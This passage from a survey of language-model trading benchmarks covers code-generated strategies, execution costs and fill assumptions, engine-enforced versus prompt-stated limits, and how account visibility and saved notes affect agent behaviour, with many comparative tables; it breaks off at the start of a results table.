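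The evidence for flipping is weaker. None of the five measures Zhang and colleagues compare counts day-to-day reversals. The prompt they describe for the Bitcoin test doesn't include the model's current holdings, so the model had little chance to be consistent with its own position. Trading was also free, so the old position shouldn't have affected the new one, and selling the day after buying was a mistake only if the outlook hadn't changed.

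The format probably made the instability worse. Because every trade moved the whole account, a slight change in the model's assessment could take the Bitcoin share from 0% to 100%. With target weights, the same change might have moved it from 48% to 52%. The experiment is a good argument against all-or-nothing signals, but it doesn't show that models can't make stable decisions in a better format.

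Zhang and colleagues have the model write a strategy once, as a Python function that turns a history of prices and indicators into a series of signals. Software then runs the function on data from 2021 to 2025 for two cryptocurrencies and five US stocks, with a cost of 0.1% per trade. They used 633 requests based on published strategies and 270 that a language model generated at three levels of difficulty. Level 1 requests include every rule, Level 2 requests leave out details such as thresholds, and Level 3 requests contain only a goal. Six models wrote 35,190 programs, and over 96% of them ran.

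| Model | Sharpe ratio, Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The models performed about equally when they only had to translate rules into code, but their results varied widely when they had to design a strategy. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, although it was the least consistent model when trading directly. Changing the temperature changed each model's overall Sharpe ratio by less than 0.01.

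However, this comparison may overstate how much more stable writing code is. Each overall figure averages 270 requests, seven assets and five attempts, which hides most of the variation between programs, whereas the direct test covered one asset for one year. Zhang and colleagues' published-strategy requests provide better evidence. Five programs for the same request differed about a tenth as much as programs for different requests. The Level 3 ranking may also partly reflect time spent in the market. The programs could only be fully invested or in cash, and Gemini 3 Pro's had more than twice the volatility of DeepSeek's on the same assets, which suggests they were invested more of the time. Staying invested was profitable in those five years because all seven assets rose.

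### What a written strategy leaves out

One objection to Zhang and colleagues' test is that it leaves out the judgement a trading test is supposed to measure. The models are never given trade results or the day's news, and they never decide whether to abandon a strategy that has stopped working. Zhang and colleagues accept that their test and sequential trading tests "probe different abilities". Anyone who plans to let a model trade every day also needs to know how much its results vary between runs. A benchmark can measure this by running each model several times and publishing the spread.

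A program can be a complete trading policy, with rules for what to do after a loss or when a position grows too large, but the model has to think of those situations in advance. The reply therefore goes too far if it treats code as having no sequential judgement. AlphaForgeBench limits such rules more than it needs to, because the function receives prices and indicators but not the account. The programs in AlphaOpsBench receive their current holdings and open orders every minute, so their rules can depend on both.

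Zhang and colleagues also argue that code solves the memory problem because a program keeps track of its own state, but this works only if the model writes the program correctly. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) gave models plain-language descriptions of Bitcoin strategies and compared the resulting programs with correct versions, one 15-minute period at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 57.5% of 200 strategies exactly. For another 27.5%, its program ran without an error but chose a different position from the correct version in more than a tenth of the periods in which either program held or called for a position.

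One mistake they found was in the placement of a stop, a rule that sells after the price falls by a given amount. Suppose a strategy buys at $100 and should sell if the price falls 5% below that. If the price drops to $98, $96 and then $94, a correct program sells at about $95. A faulty program that measures the 5% from the latest price lowers its stop to $93.10, $91.20 and then $89.30, and keeps holding. It would sell only if the price fell 5% within a single period, so a slow decline could wipe out most of the position's value.

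Errors like this are hard to spot by reading the code. *QuantCode-Bench* (2026) checks whether a program runs and trades, and has a language model judge whether it matches the request. When Wang and colleagues applied that last check to Opus's programs, it passed all 55 faulty ones. Similar Sharpe ratios don't prove that a translation is correct either, so the close results at Level 1 of AlphaForgeBench may hide such errors. However, Wang and colleagues used deliberately intricate strategies, and some of the mismatches may come from ambiguous descriptions.

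Runs also differ when the model writes code. In *AlphaOpsBench*, which mainly tested Qwen3.8-27B, repeated attempts at the same request made substantially different economic choices. For example, one request allows a program either to sell "yes" above 98 cents or to buy "no" below 2 cents, which need different prices and holdings. On the controlled tasks, only 35 of 180 attempts passed every check when the model designed and coded a strategy in one step, and 20 of 180 when it wrote the design first. Yet 99% of the scheduled market replays ran to completion, so running without errors is weak evidence that a program does what was requested.

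A model that trades directly can follow a poor choice with a better one the next day, but a program that a model writes repeats the poor choice for as long as it runs. A firm that wants models to write strategies should therefore test several programs for each request and compare their trades as well as their returns.

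## Execution constraints: costs, fills, limits and who enforces them

A model's decision may be a target weight, an order or a program, but the account only gets the trade that the market and the harness allow. The difference between the requested trade and the executed one can be larger than the difference between two models.

### An order's path to the account

Suppose a model manages $100,000 and orders 400 shares of a stock. The highest price any buyer offers (the bid) is $49.97, and the lowest price any seller accepts (the ask) is $50.03. At the midpoint of $50.00, the order is worth $20,000, or 20% of the account.

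The harness first checks that the stock exists, that the account can pay for the order and that the new position wouldn't break a limit. These checks can greatly affect results. In same-day option trading, *LiveOption* rejected between 7.0% and 66.1% of orders on risk grounds, depending on the model.

A valid order takes time to reach the market, and the price may move in the meantime. A buyer who wants the shares as soon as the order arrives has to pay the ask. In this example, the ask is $50.03, 3 cents above the midpoint, but sellers offer only 300 shares at that price, and the next 100 cost $50.06 each. The higher price a buyer pays after using up the best offers is one form of price impact. The broker also charges a $5 fee.

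| Cost | Calculation | Amount | Share of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the bid-ask spread | 400 × $0.03 | $12 | 6 basis points |
| Price impact | 100 × $0.03 | $3 | 1.5 basis points |
| Fee | Flat charge | $5 | 2.5 basis points |
| Total | | $20 | 10 basis points |

If the model's order had capped the price at $50.03, it would have bought only 300 shares. This partial fill would have left the position at 15% of the account instead of 20%. In a thin market, an order may not fill at all. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models traded with real money on prediction markets, and orders often failed because nobody would trade at the model's price. The paper's simulated accounts filled every order, so the simulated returns may include trades that a real account couldn't have made.

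After an order fills, the trade settles, and money and assets change hands. US share trades settle on the next business day. A prediction-market contract pays out only once the outcome is known, so the money is tied up until then unless the trader can sell. An option may settle in shares, so a trader who sold one may suddenly need the shares or the cash to pay for them.

A trader who borrows must also meet a margin requirement, the minimum share of a position that she must own outright. Suppose she puts up $10,000, borrows another $10,000 and buys $20,000 of stock. If the stock falls 30%, she holds $14,000 of stock and owes $10,000, so her own share is $4,000, or 29% of the position. If the requirement is 30%, she has to add money or sell, even if she expects the stock to recover.

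### What the costs add up to

For a trade worth V dollars, the cost is roughly

V × (half-spread + fee + impact),

with each term as a fraction of the price. To estimate the yearly cost, we multiply the fraction of the account traded each day by the cost per dollar and by 252 trading days. An account that trades 20% of its value daily at 10 basis points loses 0.20 × 0.10% × 252, or about 5% a year.

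Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, give a much higher figure for systems that trade daily. They estimate that costs of 10 to 20 basis points for a purchase and a sale together can take 25 to 50 percentage points off the yearly return. This is right if the system buys and sells its whole portfolio every day and we add up the daily costs without compounding. With compounding, the account would lose 22% to 40%. They also note that many published returns leave out costs, including a 405% gain over three years for a system called HedgeAgents.

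Impact is the hardest term to estimate. The benchmark that Wang built uses a common approximation,

impact = σ × √(order size / average daily volume),

where σ is the standard deviation of the stock's daily returns. If σ is 2%, a $10,000 order in a stock that trades $1 billion a day has an impact of about 0.6 basis points. At the benchmark's maximum order size, 1% of daily volume, the impact is 20 basis points. A small account in large US stocks can therefore ignore impact, but a large fund can't.

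### Changing one convention at a time

Readers of a published backtest can't easily tell how much of the return depends on its trading assumptions. Nguyen and Pham cite the trading agent FinMem, whose reported 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss when other researchers retested it. The retest included trading costs but also covered a different period, so it doesn't show how much of the change was due to costs.

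In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing one convention at a time. They tested six kinds of forecasting model, from a simple momentum rule to a Transformer, on 439 US and 186 Chinese stocks from 2016 to 2024. None was a language model. Each portfolio held the top-scoring tenth of stocks in equal amounts. In the correct backtest, models used data up to one day's close and traded at the next morning's open. The table shows how much each change added to the Sharpe ratio, first for ridge regression (a simple linear model) with a five-day forecast, then averaged over four more complex models.

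| Change to the backtest | Ridge regression, US | Four complex models, US | Four complex models, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade at the same day's open, with data up to its close | +21.65 | +12.04 | +15.94 |
| Include the next three days in the indicators | +19.43 | +12.10 | +15.68 |
| Trade at the same day's close | −0.03 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Rescale the data with averages from the whole period | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
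| Estimate links between stocks partly from later returns | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.11 |

In the correct version, ridge regression had a Sharpe ratio of 0.68, so the first two changes turn an ordinary result into an impossible one. Suppose a stock opens at $50 and closes at $53. The faulty backtest picks the stock because it rose that day, but buys it at that morning's $50. Even the momentum rule, which needs no training, gained more than 5 points this way. When Zhang and colleagues hid the data from after the open, the inflated result for ridge regression collapsed.

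Trading at the same day's close mattered much less because the data and the price come from the same moment. A real trader couldn't do this exactly, since the closing price is final only when trading ends, but a simulated agent can't buy at a price from before the news. Some individual effects were larger than the averages, though. For one model on Chinese stocks, the change raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.93 to 1.41, which could easily reorder a leaderboard. The result may not carry over to agents that read news, because companies often publish important news soon after the close.

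### Resting and immediate orders

A trader can try to avoid paying the spread by using a resting order, which waits at a stated price until someone accepts it. An immediate order accepts a price that another trader already offers. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tests both kinds by replaying the order book (the list of waiting orders) of the prediction exchange Kalshi. The replay covers four events from January 2026, on the price of Bitcoin, the temperature in New York and two American football outcomes. It contains about 379,000 order-book snapshots and 297,000 trades.

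In the replay, a resting order joins a queue behind the contracts that other traders have already offered to buy or sell at the same price. The simulator uses the recorded trades to work out when the order would have filled. The fee per contract is 7% of p(1 − p) for immediate orders and 1.75% of p(1 − p) for resting ones, where p is the price in dollars. If the bid is 48 cents and the ask is 52, a buyer can pay 52 cents immediately plus a fee of about 1.75 cents, or place a resting order at 48 cents, which has a fee of about 0.44 cents but might not fill.

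| | Immediate order | Resting order |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 52.00¢ | 48.00¢ |
| Fee | 1.75¢ | 0.44¢ |
| Total | 53.75¢ | 48.44¢ |
| When it fills | At once | Later or never |

The resting order saves the buyer 5.3 cents if it fills. But if good news arrives first, the price rises and she buys nothing, and if bad news arrives, sellers accept her 48 cents and she ends up with contracts that are now worth less. Traders call this adverse selection. A simulator that filled every resting order would give the agent the savings without the missed trades.

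Arora and Malpani tested three agents, each with $1,000 per event.

| Agent | Contracts traded | Profit | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3¢ |
| Random trades | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2¢ |
| Fixed rule, mostly resting orders | 714 | +$66.68 | +9.3¢ |

GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now outdated model, lost over 20 times as much as the random agent. It lost slightly less per contract, so its larger total loss came from trading more. The fixed rule bought when a price fell unusually far below its recent average. It made $64 of its $67 profit on the Bitcoin event, so the result is weak evidence that either the rule or its resting orders would work elsewhere.

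### Splitting a large order

Traders who need to buy or sell a large amount usually split it into small orders to limit their impact. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* tests whether a model can do this better than an even schedule, using 210 orders in Shenzhen-listed stocks from April 2026, each repeated eight times. The model first plans how to divide the order between five-minute slots, then makes adjustments minute by minute. The plan gets at most 30% of the weight, and each adjustment stays between half and one and a half times the even amount.

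With immediate orders, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got prices 1.02 basis points better than the even schedule (95% interval 0.15 to 2.12), and GPT-5.4's were 0.52 basis points better (0.00 to 1.05). The gains with resting orders were nearly the same.

Resting orders nevertheless got worse prices overall. Compared with the average market price during the order, the even schedule did 3.3 basis points worse with immediate orders and 5.0 worse with resting ones. Part of the reason is that any remainder had to trade immediately in the final minute, at prices 7.4 basis points worse than the average, but earlier trades were also 4.8 worse. The simulator's fill rule probably contributed, because a resting buy order fills only when the ask falls to its price, which happens mainly when the market is falling. In a real market, some sellers would have accepted the bid.

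The main simulation also let an order of any size fill at the best price. When the simulator limited each fill to the shares available at that price, DeepSeek's gain over the even schedule shrank from 1.02 to 0.67 basis points.

The test doesn't support the study's estimate that a fund trading $100 billion a year could save about $10 million by using the model. The test orders averaged about $21,000, and the simulation left out any effect they might have on prices. A fund of that size would place far larger orders, and the main reason to split large orders is to limit their effect on prices.

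### LiveOption and the half-cent spread

LiveOption tests eight models on three kinds of option trading, using market data from 2025.

| Task | What the agent does | Starting account | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | Keeps its shares and either buys options to protect them or sells options for income | 10,000 shares plus 20% of their value in cash | Five assets, weekly decisions for a year |
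| Earnings | Bets on price moves around company results | $50,000 | 95 announcements |
| Same-day | Trades options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and closes every position by the end of the day | $100,000 | 102 days, a decision every 15 minutes |

When the task was to protect the shares, all eight models earned 3 to 14 percentage points less than an investor who simply held them. The lower returns aren't necessarily a failure, because protection costs money, as insurance does, and seven of the eight models had smaller drawdowns. When the task was to earn income, seven of the eight earned less than the shares alone, although on average the models beat a fixed option-selling rule by 17.5 points.

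In the earnings task, seven models lost money on average. GPT-5.6 Terra gained 0.40% per announcement, with an interval from −1.10% to +1.95%. In same-day trading, average daily results ranged from −0.73% to +0.14%. Three models had positive averages, but all eight intervals included zero, and every model lost money on its median day.

Those same-day results assumed almost no spread. Orders filled at the midpoint plus a hundredth of a cent, with a commission of 65 cents per contract. LiveOption then recalculated the same trades with the median half-spread observed in the market, half a cent. Option prices are per share and a standard contract covers 100 shares, so this adds about 50 cents per contract. The three positive averages were no longer positive, the average result across models fell from −0.22% to −0.45% a day, and the ranking of the models changed.

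Adding half a cent in spread costs doubled the average loss, although no model had been clearly profitable before. The test may overstate this effect because it kept the agents' decisions fixed, and an agent that saw the wider spread might have traded less. The other two tasks lacked comparable data on quoted prices, so their results may still omit part of the trading cost.

### Limits in the prompt or in the engine

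A benchmark can state a limit in the prompt, enforce it in the software that handles orders (the engine), or do both. Prediction Arena's prompt gave general guidance on position sizes, while its engine blocked any trade that the account couldn't pay for or that put more than 15% of the account into one market. Raven-Agent's team preferred coded limits partly because models in Prediction Arena had reportedly ignored written ones. The Prediction Arena paper doesn't support this comparison, because it did not test prompt limits against coded ones.

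Wang tested rules in the prompt, including an instruction for GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its account in cash whenever the prompt described the market as uncertain or "risk-off" (meaning investors are avoiding risk). In all six pairs of runs, the agent held less stock with the rule than without it, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. With the rule, its maximum drawdown was 9.4 points smaller, and its return didn't change measurably.

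Models may follow a rule like Wang's even if they ignore other written advice. The rule gave a number, and the prompt included the model's cash share and the state of the market, so the model could easily check whether it was complying. General guidance on position sizes leaves much more to judgement. In PredictionMarketBench, GPT-4.1-nano traded 25 times as many contracts as the random agent, even though its prompt contained advice to be conservative. Nobody ran it without that advice, though, and it might have traded even more.

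Another difference is that Wang measured average behaviour, whereas a limit has to hold for every order. An agent that decides once a week makes about 50 decisions a year. An agent in Prediction Arena decided every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days, which comes to between 1,800 and 5,500 decisions. If each broke a rule once in a thousand decisions, the weekly agent would probably get through the year without a violation, but the Prediction Arena agent would break the rule two to five times in its 57 days.

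Wang's agent also didn't treat its cash rules as exact limits. Another version of the prompt required at least 30% cash at all times. Even a fully invested agent would have needed to cut its stock allocation by only 30 percentage points to comply, but the average cut was 36.7. The rule seems to have made the agent more cautious in general. An engine enforcing the same rule would have allowed it to hold up to 70% in stocks.

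Evaluators also cannot safely rely on models to limit their own positions. Wang gave three models accounts that allowed positions of up to twice their equity, and none borrowed. But in Elm Wealth's Crystal Ball game, models made bets worth many times their wealth.

An engine enforces only the limits its designers thought of. Prediction Arena's 15% cap applied to what a model had paid for a position, so a $1,500 position in a $10,000 account could double in value and make up 26% of the account without breaking the rule. The cap also applied to each market separately, so it didn't limit the total held in related markets. One Grok model lost 9% in a single session when several related positions settled against it.

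A cap can also limit good trades. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give the example of an event that is 90% likely and priced at 60 cents. The Kelly stake would be 75% of the account, and half Kelly would be 37.5%, both far above the 15% cap. All the models that recognised this opportunity could end up with the same position, so the benchmark would provide little evidence of how well they size their bets.

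If the engine enforces a limit that the prompt doesn't mention, the model may waste orders on trades it can't make. But when LiveOption removed the task's rules from the prompts of three same-day traders, trades per day rose only from 29.5 to 30.7, and average maximum drawdown from 4.4% to 4.5%. The rules in the prompt may have added little because the engine still checked every order.

Wang recommends setting limits in both the prompt and the account. This is sensible because the prompt can influence how the model trades within the limits, while the engine guarantees that it can't exceed them. The engine should also record each order's requested size before reducing or rejecting it. Otherwise, a reckless model whose orders are limited by the engine could look the same as a careful one.

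### The assumptions inside a simulator

Each mechanism added to a simulator needs another assumption, which is one objection to detailed simulators. PredictionMarketBench and the study of large orders use different rules for filling resting orders, and neither rule is obviously right. PredictionMarketBench also leaves out delays, the exchange's own priority rules and the reactions of other traders, so in a replay, a seller who would have raised her price after a large purchase keeps selling at the old price. LiveOption's spread test applies one typical spread to every trade, although spreads tend to widen when prices move quickly. A complicated simulator also gives its designers more settings to choose, and some choices will favour particular agents.

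However, leaving the spread out of a benchmark also means assuming a value for it, zero, which is too low for an agent that trades immediately. A detailed simulator may be wrong in either direction, but its error will often be smaller.

How much detail a simulator needs depends on the kind of order. For a small immediate order, it needs little more than the quoted prices, the amounts on offer and the fee schedule, all of which researchers can often get. For a resting order, it also has to estimate the order's place in the queue and which incoming orders would have filled it. A benchmark that allows resting orders should therefore report results under both a generous and a strict fill rule. If the models rank differently under the two rules, the benchmark hasn't established which model trades better. The designers could then place a sample of the same orders with small amounts of real money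 to see which rule better matches actual fills.

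## Account state and memory: what the agent carries from one decision to the next

Every fill changes the account, but a language model gets information about its earlier trades only from the prompt, tools that look up the account, or notes the harness has saved. An evaluator therefore has to track three records, which can disagree.

| Record | Location | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True account state | The broker's or simulator's ledger | 200 shares and $80,000 in cash |
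| Displayed state | The prompt, or a tool's reply | "No shares", because the last fill hasn't reached the display |
| Notes and history | Text that the agent saves or the harness adds | "Bought on Monday. Don't chase rallies." |

### The same forecast with different holdings

Suppose two agents each manage $100,000 and want 20% of it in the same stock, which trades at $100. An agent with no shares should buy 200, and an agent that already has 200 should do nothing.

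Suppose a model has no access to its holdings and the evidence stays the same for three days. Each day the model reaches the same conclusion and sends the same order.

| Day | Order | True position | Share of the account | Loss if the stock falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Buy 200 | 200 shares | 20% | 2% |
| Tuesday | Buy 200 | 400 shares | 40% | 4% |
| Wednesday | Buy 200 | 600 shares | 60% | 6% |

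Each order would make sense if the account held no shares, but by Wednesday the position is three times the intended size. A target weight of 20% would have prevented the repeated purchases. *From Knowing to Doing* also instructs models in its prompt not to buy more of a position already near its target weight, but a model can follow that instruction only if it has the position's current weight.

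### Trading without seeing the portfolio

*LiveOption* measured the effect of removing a model's portfolio from its context. Three models each traded same-day options in 24 matched pairs of sessions, with the portfolio included in one session of each pair and omitted from the other.

| Model | Average maximum drawdown, portfolio visible | Portfolio hidden | Mean change in return, percentage points (95% interval) | Median change |
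|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.4% | 11.3% | +2.6 (−3.3 to +9.4) | −2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.3% | 13.1% | +4.2 (−1.8 to +10.9) | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.6% | 12.7% | +0.3 (−5.1 to +6.9) | −6.0 |
| Average | 4.4% | 12.4% | +2.4 | |

Hiding the portfolio at least doubled the drawdown of all three models. Their average returns rose, though none of the changes in return was statistically significant. The typical session got worse, but a few large gains raised the average. A leaderboard of average returns would therefore have ranked the agents higher when they couldn't see what they owned.

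Average returns are a poor way to detect this kind of failure. If an agent with no edge accidentally triples its positions, its expected return is still zero, ignoring costs, and the larger swings make its average return noisier. But its drawdowns become about three times as deep, which is visible after far fewer sessions.

Repeated buying probably doesn't fully explain the deeper drawdowns, because the average number of fills per session fell from 29.5 to 16.1. A model with no information that it holds an option has no basis for selling it. If the models kept opening positions but rarely closed them before the end of the day, we would expect both fewer trades and deeper drawdowns. A record of position sizes during each session could show whether this happened.

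The effect was mixed when the same models traded around company results. Average drawdown rose for two of them but fell from 7.1% to 5.3% for DeepSeek. One likely reason is that errors have less time to accumulate in this task. The three models made about four to six calls per announcement, compared with 84 to 102 per same-day session.

Models can also misjudge their holdings when the portfolio is visible. In the main runs of *LiveOption*, some agents sent an order to close a position they had already closed. An agent that owns two option contracts and sells both twice ends up owing two, which is a new bet in the opposite direction. In a replay of the recorded decisions, a check against such orders intervened in 43 of Qwen3-235B's 102 same-day sessions, 17 of GPT-OSS-120B's and none of GPT-5.6 Terra's. The check changed average returns by at most 0.3 percentage points, but it improved Qwen's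 worst session from −7.4% to −4.6%.

### Having notes, using them and gaining from them

*LiveMACE* tested notes separately from knowledge of what the account holds. Five models traded cryptocurrencies and US stocks from 13 April to 13 May 2026, with $10,000 of simulated money per account and a decision every four hours. Each model ran one account with notes and one without. In both, the model could look up its balance, positions and recent decisions, so the notes were the only intended difference.

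Each note recorded a market condition, what happened next and a rule for similar situations. When the agent searched its notes, the software ranked them mostly by similarity to the query and partly by age. The software also rejected new notes that nearly duplicated old ones. Three language models judged whether each agent searched its notes at sensible times and acted on what it found.

| Model | Searches | Notes saved | Use of notes, 0 to 1 | Return without notes | With notes | Maximum drawdown without notes | With notes |
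|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 332 | 1 | 0.76 | 3.45% | 1.99% | 1.41% | 1.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 712 | 41 | 0.68 | −0.12% | 1.78% | 2.70% | 0.13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 319 | 93 | 0.50 | 3.46% | 2.14% | 2.42% | 2.36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 291 | 12 | 0.86 | −2.07% | 0.84% | 4.31% | 1.01% |
| Qwen3-Max | 415 | 11 | 0.74 | 6.83% | 0.33% | 2.84% | 1.33% |

All three judges rated Grok's use of its notes the best and Gemini's the worst, though Grok saved only 12 notes and Gemini saved the most. GPT-5.4 searched its notes 332 times but saved only one, a warning against buying Bitcoin and Ether near their recent highs. The rule never went out of date because a "recent high" moves with the price, and in 88% of the decisions examined, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had nothing new to save.

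Good use of notes didn't reliably lead to higher returns. GPT-5.4 had the second-best score for using notes but earned less with them than without them, while DeepSeek had the second-worst score and earned more with them.

The clearest benefit was lower risk. Drawdown fell for four of the five models, and losses in the worst 5% of intervals shrank for all five. But any account can reduce its losses by holding more cash, and the notes seem to have worked partly in this way. In early May, DeepSeek found a rule to wait for higher trading volume, and it left $9,330 in cash while its other account lost money. Qwen's notes included an instruction to keep its existing positions, and it missed a rise in the cryptocurrency Solana that its other account profited from.

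A fairer test compares the account with notes to a mix of cash and the account without notes that has a similar drawdown. If Qwen had kept half its money in cash and traded the other half as it did without notes, it would have made about 3.4% with a drawdown of 1.4%. With notes, it made 0.33% with nearly the same drawdown. If Grok had kept about three quarters of its money in cash and traded the rest as it did without notes, it would have lost 0.5%, whereas with notes it gained 0.84%. By this standard, notes helped DeepSeek and Grok and hurt the other three. However, each result comes from one pair of accounts over one month, and two runs of the same model can differ widely even under the same conditions.

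### How much credit a note deserves

Many trading agents rate their notes by the results of the trades that used them. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) shows that these ratings mostly reflect how the market moved. Suppose a portfolio gains 3.1% on average when the agent uses a note and 2.9% when it doesn't. The usual method credits the note with 3.1%, but the note added only 0.2 percentage points. If the market then falls and the two results are −2.9% and −3.1%, the usual method gives the note a rating of −2.9%, although it again added 0.2 percentage points.

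Wu and colleagues have the model draft the same decision eight times with different combinations of four notes. A note's contribution is the average result of the four drafts that include it minus the average of the four that don't. Each draft's result is its return less a penalty for risk. All eight drafts face the same market, so the subtraction cancels most of the market's effect.

On real market data, the usual credit had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the result of a portfolio that held equal amounts of every asset, while the measured contributions had almost no correlation with it. On one benchmark, notes had a detectable effect in only two to four of 56 months, about as many as expected by chance. On another, notes changed results on about 85% of days, but a note's past contributions didn't predict its later ones.

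The agent that Wu and colleagues built relies on its ratings of notes only after those ratings have predicted results on new dates. Until then, it holds close to equal amounts of each asset. On two benchmarks it finished at most 2.2% below the equal-weight portfolio, while the best of the agents that learned from experience in the usual way finished 15% to 38% below it. This is better evidence for ignoring unproven notes than for the value of notes, because an agent that stays near equal weights can't fall far behind the equal-weight portfolio.

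The method is also limited in sequential trading because it scores each draft over a single holding period. If a note leads the agent to keep cash for a better opportunity next month, the note's score doesn't include any gain from that opportunity.

### Notes that reinforce a mistake

*RetailAgent* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model reads its own notes. The model saw a stock's price history during the day, without the company's name, and repeatedly chose whether to hold the stock or stay out before seeing the next return. The study compared returns while the model held the stock with returns while it stayed out, adjusting for how often it held. In a simplified example, a stock gains 0.3% in each of two intervals and loses 0.1% in each of two others. A model that holds it only during the losing intervals has a timing gap of −0.4 percentage points, even though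 the stock rose over the day.

Timing was consistently negative across model families, time horizons and ways of presenting prices. The effect became much weaker when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of the model's saved actions, so it came from when the model held the stock rather than how often.

With its own notes in the prompt, the model behaved more persistently, which might reduce the day-to-day reversals that AlphaForgeBench criticises. However, its timing got worse on the days when it used both actions for the same stock.

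Timing can be measured only on days when the model takes both actions, because if it holds a stock all day, there are no returns to compare. If notes make the model switch less often, they also change which days enter the comparison, and this could explain some of the apparent decline.

A history can mislead a model even when it contains no advice. *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026) describes a language model trained on a simulated order book in which the next event depends only on the book's current state. In one example, two histories led to the same state, so the model's predictions should have been identical. They differed by 0.385 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After one history, the model gave a high probability to a buy order at a certain price, and after the other it favoured a sell order at a different price. A trading agent could make the same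 mistake by treating an identical portfolio differently after a winning week than after a losing one. Some difference is reasonable when the losses are evidence that a forecast was wrong, but its size should depend on that evidence.

### When the software does the remembering

In the trading system that Jia and colleagues built, fixed rules make later decisions depend on what the account already holds. The system ranks stocks by their recent price gains and aims to hold the top ten. A later version can keep a stock it already owns as long as the stock stays in the top fifteen. An account that already owns the twelfth-ranked stock can keep it, but other accounts can't buy it. Two accounts with the same rules and data can therefore hold different stocks indefinitely.

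The rule prevents trades triggered by a stock moving only a place or two in the ranking, but it can also delay the sale of a stock that is getting worse. Earlier versions of the system sold only part of some positions, so the account could still hold stocks from old selections and own more than ten in total.

These details greatly affected the results. When Jia and colleagues reconstructed the strategy from historical data, the simulated return was 25.8 percentage points higher than the paper-trading account's actual return over the same dates. Part of the gap came from leftover holdings and a period when orders didn't fill. The language model can't have caused the gap, since the account ran on substitute scores throughout. Evaluators comparing models in such a system should start them with the same holdings and version of the rules.

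### Is the model or the harness at fault?

A position of the wrong size can come from either the model or the software around it. In the earlier example, the ledger already shows the intended 200 shares. The saved prompt and order are usually enough to tell whether the model or the software caused the extra purchase.

| Displayed holdings | What happened next | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
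| 200 shares | The model bought 200 more "to reach 20%" | Model |
| No shares | The model bought 200 | Harness |
| 200 shares | The model chose to hold, but the software sent Monday's order again | Harness |
| No shares, just after a reply confirming the purchase | The model bought 200 more | Both |

*LiveMACE* tested one set of accounts with a rule that limited each asset to 15% of the account. GPT-5.4 broke the rule about 31 times per 100 decisions, and Qwen3-Max about 36 times. The models generally took the rule into account, but they made mistakes when combining their existing position, the new order and recent price moves. They also tended to aim for 15% without leaving a margin. For example, an agent with 12% of its account in Bitcoin that buys another 4% ends up with 16%, even though the order looks small.

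In another account, Gemini's trade went through, but when it checked its positions, the display still showed the old ones. Gemini treated the trade as delayed and repeated it several times. *LiveMACE* attributes this to a defect in the environment, which its team has since fixed, and excludes the whole run. Excluding it is right for a ranking because no other model faced the same fault. But real account displays can lag too, and a careful trader would check whether the first order had filled before sending another. A benchmark could test this by delaying the display by the same amount for every model.

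A model's written reasoning can make a harness problem look like a model problem. On the cryptocurrency platform that Barton and colleagues run, prompts asked agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange would liquidate their position. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the decisions that opened a position, but stating it did not change the size they chose. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions for which agents stated the distance, compared with 1.2% of the others. A user's slider setting largely determined how much the agents borrowed, even though these results make it look as if they ignored their own arithmetic. Barton and colleagues conclude that the fix has to be in the software that handles orders.

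The information displayed by the harness also matters. The same platform's prompts listed the three assets with the largest gains. Agents bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although assets on either side of the cut-off were otherwise statistically alike. An evaluator who saw only the trades might mistake this effect for a strong preference for the third asset.

A test can separate the two causes by changing one part at a time. Barton and colleagues saved 416 situations from live trading and gave each one to several frontier models. The models' decisions were statistically indistinguishable in quality, although some model families were much more consistent in their choices than others. Because this comparison holds the harness and the account fixed, it can reveal differences between models, but not how each model would handle an account shaped by its own earlier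 trades.

Researchers can also keep the model and the market fixed and change the holdings. In the example at the start of this section, a model with a 20% target for the stock should buy 200 shares if it has none, do nothing if it has 200 and sell 200 if it has 400. If it is shown its holdings and still buys 200 shares each time, it isn't using that information. This check needs only a few calls and no market data, so a benchmark could run it before every long test.

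The cause of a failure should determine how a benchmark reports the run. *LiveMACE* also excluded a Grok run in which some replies requested huge numbers of nearly identical tool calls, 1,363 in one case, and the agent never completed the trading schedule. The run's partial returns can't be compared with returns from a full month of trading. But unlike Gemini's stale display, this failure probably came from the model, so a benchmark should include it in the model's reported failure rate.

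## What full-length trading tests have found, and how rankings compare with static scores

In the main full-length trading tests, most models lost money or failed to clearly beat buying at the start and holding. Besides KellyBench, Prediction Arena and LiveTradeBench, two tests cover stocks and cryptocurrencies. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had models trade shares in 20 large US companies. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used the Agent Market Arena, in which agents traded two stocks and two cryptocurrencies.

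| Test | Period | Models | Comparison | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
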